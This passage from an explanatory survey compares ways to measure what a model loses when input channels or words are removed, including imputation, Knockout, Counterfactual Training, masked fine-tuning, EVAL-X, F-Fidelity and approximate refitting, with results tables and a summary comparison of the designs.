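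Filling in removed words with a language model has worked poorly in practice. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested text classifiers after removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. One of their removal operators used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to generate ten replacements, and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 percentage points below that of the best simple operator, and it was over ten times slower. Lost information cannot explain the difference, because the same words were missing for every operator. Having too few replacements does not explain it either, because ten did slightly better than 25, 50 or 100 during tuning. With most of a sentence gone, BERT probably had too little left to guess from, and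 its wrong guesses may have outweighed the surviving words.

Imputing faces would be even harder. The imputer would need to generate mouth shapes that fit the signs in each frame, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that averaging over draws works badly for inputs with so many dimensions.

### Training once with random gaps

Knockout, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, needs no imputer. The researcher trains one model and keeps changing which inputs are missing:

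1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Choose at random which inputs to hide, without looking at their values or the right answers. In about half of the batches, hide nothing.
3. Replace each hidden input with a fixed placeholder.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, as usual.

At test time, the researcher puts the same placeholder in the channel to be removed. The training loss is a weighted sum with one term for each pattern of missing inputs:

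total loss = Σ (probability of the pattern × average loss with that pattern missing)

A flexible enough model can minimise every loss term at once. It then gives the best prediction for complete inputs and for each incomplete set, which would otherwise take many separate models.

Hiding inputs during training works only if placeholders are distinguishable from real values. Suppose an input is 0 or 1 equally often, the outcome equals the input, and the researcher hides the input half the time by writing 0. Two thirds of the zeros are then placeholders and one third are real. The outcome is 1 for half of the placeholders and none of the real zeros, so the model learns to predict a 1/3 probability that the outcome is 1 whenever it receives a zero. The correct probability is 1/2 for a placeholder and 0 for a real zero, so the prediction is wrong in both cases. Writing −1 for hidden values avoids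 this problem.

If the data already has missing values, Nguyen and colleagues recommend marking them with a different placeholder from the one used to remove inputs, unless they are missing purely by chance. In Howard and colleagues' malware files, for example, empty text is a sign of a malicious program, so a researcher who also used empty text to remove the assembly code would give the detector a false clue.

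When Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to outline brain tumours from four types of scan, the average scan worked best as a placeholder, followed by all zeros and then all −1s. In theory, an image filled with −1s should work well because its out-of-range values can't be mistaken for a photograph, but it can make training unstable. An average image is also unlike any real one, so the network can still distinguish it from real input.

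### How close Knockout comes to separate training

In one simulation, Nguyen and colleagues classified points using two continuous inputs. An ordinary network and one trained with Knockout made almost no errors when given both inputs. Their error rates with only the first input were as follows.

| Method | Error rate with one input missing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, average filled in | 39.7% |
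| Knockout, average as placeholder | 35.5% |
| Knockout, placeholder outside the normal range | 25.6% |
| Model fitted to the first input alone | 25.3% |

So about 14 points of the ordinary network's error came from mismatch, and Knockout removed nearly all of them. But that is a simple problem with two inputs. Nguyen and colleagues say that on their harder tasks they did not compare Knockout with strong models trained separately for each pattern of missing data.

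Their prostate cancer experiment comes close to such a comparison. It used three types of scan (T2, ADC and DWI) and included a separate classifier for each. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model rates a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Scan available | Separate classifier | Three-scan model, zeros filled in | Knockout |
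|---|---|---|---|
| T2 only | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| ADC only | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| DWI only | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.736 |

Knockout agreed fairly well with the separate classifiers for T2 and DWI but did worse than the separate classifier for ADC. Its AUC was 0.774 with all three scans and 0.044 lower with ADC alone. The separate ADC classifier reached at least 0.774 without the other scans, which suggests that removing them lowers AUC by about zero.

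Knockout's advantage also depends on the score used. When only T2 was available, Knockout had an F1 of 0.639 against 0.432 for the three-scan model, but their AUCs differed by only 0.007. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a scan cancerous, so the missing scans had mostly shifted the three-scan model towards one answer, as in the malware detector. Knockout corrected that shift without making the model much better at ranking patients.

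The inputs hidden in training should resemble those hidden in the test. Nguyen and colleagues classified each tree from an aerial photograph and a street photograph, after a network had converted each photograph into a list of numbers. When tested with only the street view, the classifier's F1 in one city was 0.417 after training with whole views hidden and 0.381 after training with individual numbers hidden. The sign language translator should therefore be trained with the face hidden for entire videos, not just for short spans.

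Even with Knockout, a researcher who wants to know whether a learner needs a channel still has to train a model that never receives it. A model trained with Knockout receives the channel some of the time, so it keeps any skill that the channel helped it to learn. Nguyen and colleagues used this effect in a task where about 65% of the training labels on small photographs were wrong. The extra inputs were the identity of the person who chose the label and how long they took. Networks that never had this information classified 51.1% of test images correctly, compared with 57.4% for networks trained with Knockout and tested without the information.

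### Language models that can handle blanks

Hase and colleagues use similar training for text but justify it differently. They point out that when a trained model's confidence falls after an ablation, the cause is known, because the researcher changed the input. Asking what the model would have done if blanks had been familiar means asking about a different model.

One objection to ordinary ablation is that its results, which are meant to reflect what a model learned from data, can partly reflect chance. Consider a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with a blank and subtracts the new output from the old one. The model was never trained on blanks, so its output for one depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Two models that treat every real word identically could therefore produce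 different importance scores for the same word.

I think this is a better argument than the usual appeal to distribution shift, because it gives even someone interested in only one trained model a reason to care.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every training example with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. In one experiment, they halved the number of passes over the data to make up for the larger batches, so the copies required little or no extra computation. Across six datasets, accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The choice of removal operator hardly mattered after this training, whereas before it had made a difference of up to 10 points between simple operators.

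Training with blanks also changed how much words seemed to matter. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by 52 points in ordinary models and by 36 points in the models that Hase and colleagues trained with blanks. Some of that difference is probably because the ordinary models had not seen blanks in training, but the two groups of models may also use words differently.

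In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) apply the idea to RoBERTa. Its pre-training hides only around 15% of the text, and it may lose its ability to handle hidden words during ordinary fine-tuning. They leave half of each fine-tuning batch intact. For each example in the other half, they choose a share of the words to hide, between 0% and 100%.

When every word is hidden, only the length of the text remains, and a sensible model should do at least as well as always giving the most common answer. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse. Models fine-tuned with blanks matched that baseline, and their accuracy on complete text did not fall on any of 16 datasets. But they needed about twice as many passes over the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly on two artificial tasks.

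Madsen and colleagues also test statistically for any remaining mismatch. They record the network's internal values for randomly masked validation texts, then check whether the values for the ablated test texts look unusual by comparison. With masked fine-tuning, the values seldom looked unusual. This doesn't prove the mismatch was gone, but few ablation studies check for it at all.

Madsen and colleagues compare their results with a version of ROAR, which retrains the model after each removal. On film reviews, they measured how much faster accuracy fell when they removed the words with the largest gradients instead of random words, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. The gradient did better than random selection under both methods, scoring 40% with masked fine-tuning and 26% with retraining. They caution that the models differ and that retraining can leak the answer, so the difference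 between the two scores is not a clean measure of either problem.

Knockout, Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning all change the model that the researcher wants to explain. Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the model trained with blanks, so that the model in use is also the one under test. This suits a team building a new system but doesn't help someone studying an existing translation model. Similar accuracy on complete inputs is only weak evidence that the changed model works like the original. For example, a model trained with either of two thermometers missing would learn to use both, even if the original used only one.

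### A separate evaluator

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) present EVAL-X, which works without changing the original model. They train a second network, the evaluator, to predict the right answers from inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Researchers can then use the evaluator to measure how well any chosen set of features predicts the answer. Because the random masks carry no information about the answer, a perfectly trained evaluator gives the true probability of each answer for every set of features.

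Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against full retraining on three artificial datasets with 11 features. They trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets in each dataset, whereas EVAL-X requires only one model per dataset. They then used both the retrained models and EVAL-X to score the features chosen by four explanation methods. EVAL-X's AUC was always lower, by between 0.001 and 0.027, but it ranked the four methods in the same order except for one pair swapped on one dataset. This is the most thorough comparison with full retraining among these designs, but the networks were small and the data were simple.

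The evaluator also exposes masks that encode the answer. The explanation method L2X trains two networks together, one to select pixels and another to classify the image from the selection. On handwritten digits, it reached 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel per image. The first network had evidently recognised the digit and passed on the answer through the pixel's position. A network retrained on those selections could learn the same code. EVAL-X could not learn it because it had trained only on random selections, and its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as naming one digit every time.

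That last figure is less informative than it looks, because an image with one pixel left is far outside the evaluator's training. The evaluator was trained on images of 784 pixels, each hidden with a probability of one half, which nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy. But a low EVAL-X score on a very sparse selection may partly reflect the mismatch with the training images. Choosing the share of hidden pixels at random, as Madsen and colleagues do for words, would reduce the problem.

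Rare combinations are hardly a problem when whole channels are removed. Four channels have only 16 combinations, and if independent coin flips decided which channels to keep, each combination would appear in about a sixteenth of the training examples. One evaluator could then estimate how much information is lost without the face, the hands or both. The researcher should take both A and C from this evaluator in each case, since comparing the evaluator without faces to the original translator with them would mix the effect of the face with the difference between the two networks.

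Hase and colleagues correctly object that an evaluator may not reflect the model that performs the task. Like full retraining, EVAL-X has this limit, so it cannot show whether the original translator relies on the face.

### Shorter training and approximate refitting

Another way to save time is to adapt the trained model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model on inputs with random parts hidden and uses the result to judge attribution methods. The paper tests this approach by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's output, which produces versions whose correct ranking is known in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than existing measures did. Ranking the versions correctly is easier than accurately measuring a fall in performance, so this result does not establish that fine-tuning removes all of the fall caused by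 the mismatch between training inputs and ablated ones.

A short period of fine-tuning may end before the model has finished adapting. Haro and colleagues' hearing network needed about a million examples to recover from severe damage, even with every layer free to change. A researcher can plot the score against the amount of fine-tuning to check that the score has levelled off. Even then, the adapted model will have learned from the complete input, as with Knockout.

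Gao and colleagues avoid most of the training by keeping the original weights and approximating the network's output as a linear function of small changes to them. They then find the best changes for the reduced input by linear regression, with a penalty that keeps the changes small. In the example with two correlated inputs, the model starts with a coefficient of 1 for X₁. With no penalty, the regression adds 0.9 and reproduces the retrained model exactly. If the penalty shrinks the change to 0.6, the loss is 0.28 instead of 0.19, which overstates the value of the missing input.

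The approximation is good for a deep network only if full retraining would leave the weights close to where they started. That is doubtful when the network has to process its remaining inputs in a new way, as Haro and colleagues' network did.

### Comparing the designs

The table is for a researcher who wants to remove several channels, one at a time. "Compensation" means that the model can make fuller use of the remaining channels in its predictions.

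| Design | Model examined | Number of trainings | Mismatch removed | Compensation allowed | Leakage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time ablation | The original | None | No | No | Low, because no model trains on the masks |
| Full retraining | A new model for each channel | One per channel | Yes, if training goes well | Yes | High if the masks vary with the answer |
| Conditional imputation | The original, plus an imputer | One or more, for the imputer | Yes, if both models are good | Yes, through the imputer | Low, though the imputer may add outside knowledge |
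| Knockout, Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning | One new or fine-tuned model | One | Mostly, for gaps like those in training | Yes | Low, because the training masks are random |
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator | One | Mostly, for gaps like those in training | Yes | Low, because the training masks are random |
| *F-Fidelity* | A fine-tuned copy of the original | One short one | Partly or mostly, depending on the fine-tuning | Some | Low, because the training masks are random |
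| Gao and colleagues' approximation | An approximate new model for each channel | One regression per channel | Partly or mostly, depending on the penalty | Only through small changes in the weights | As for full retraining |
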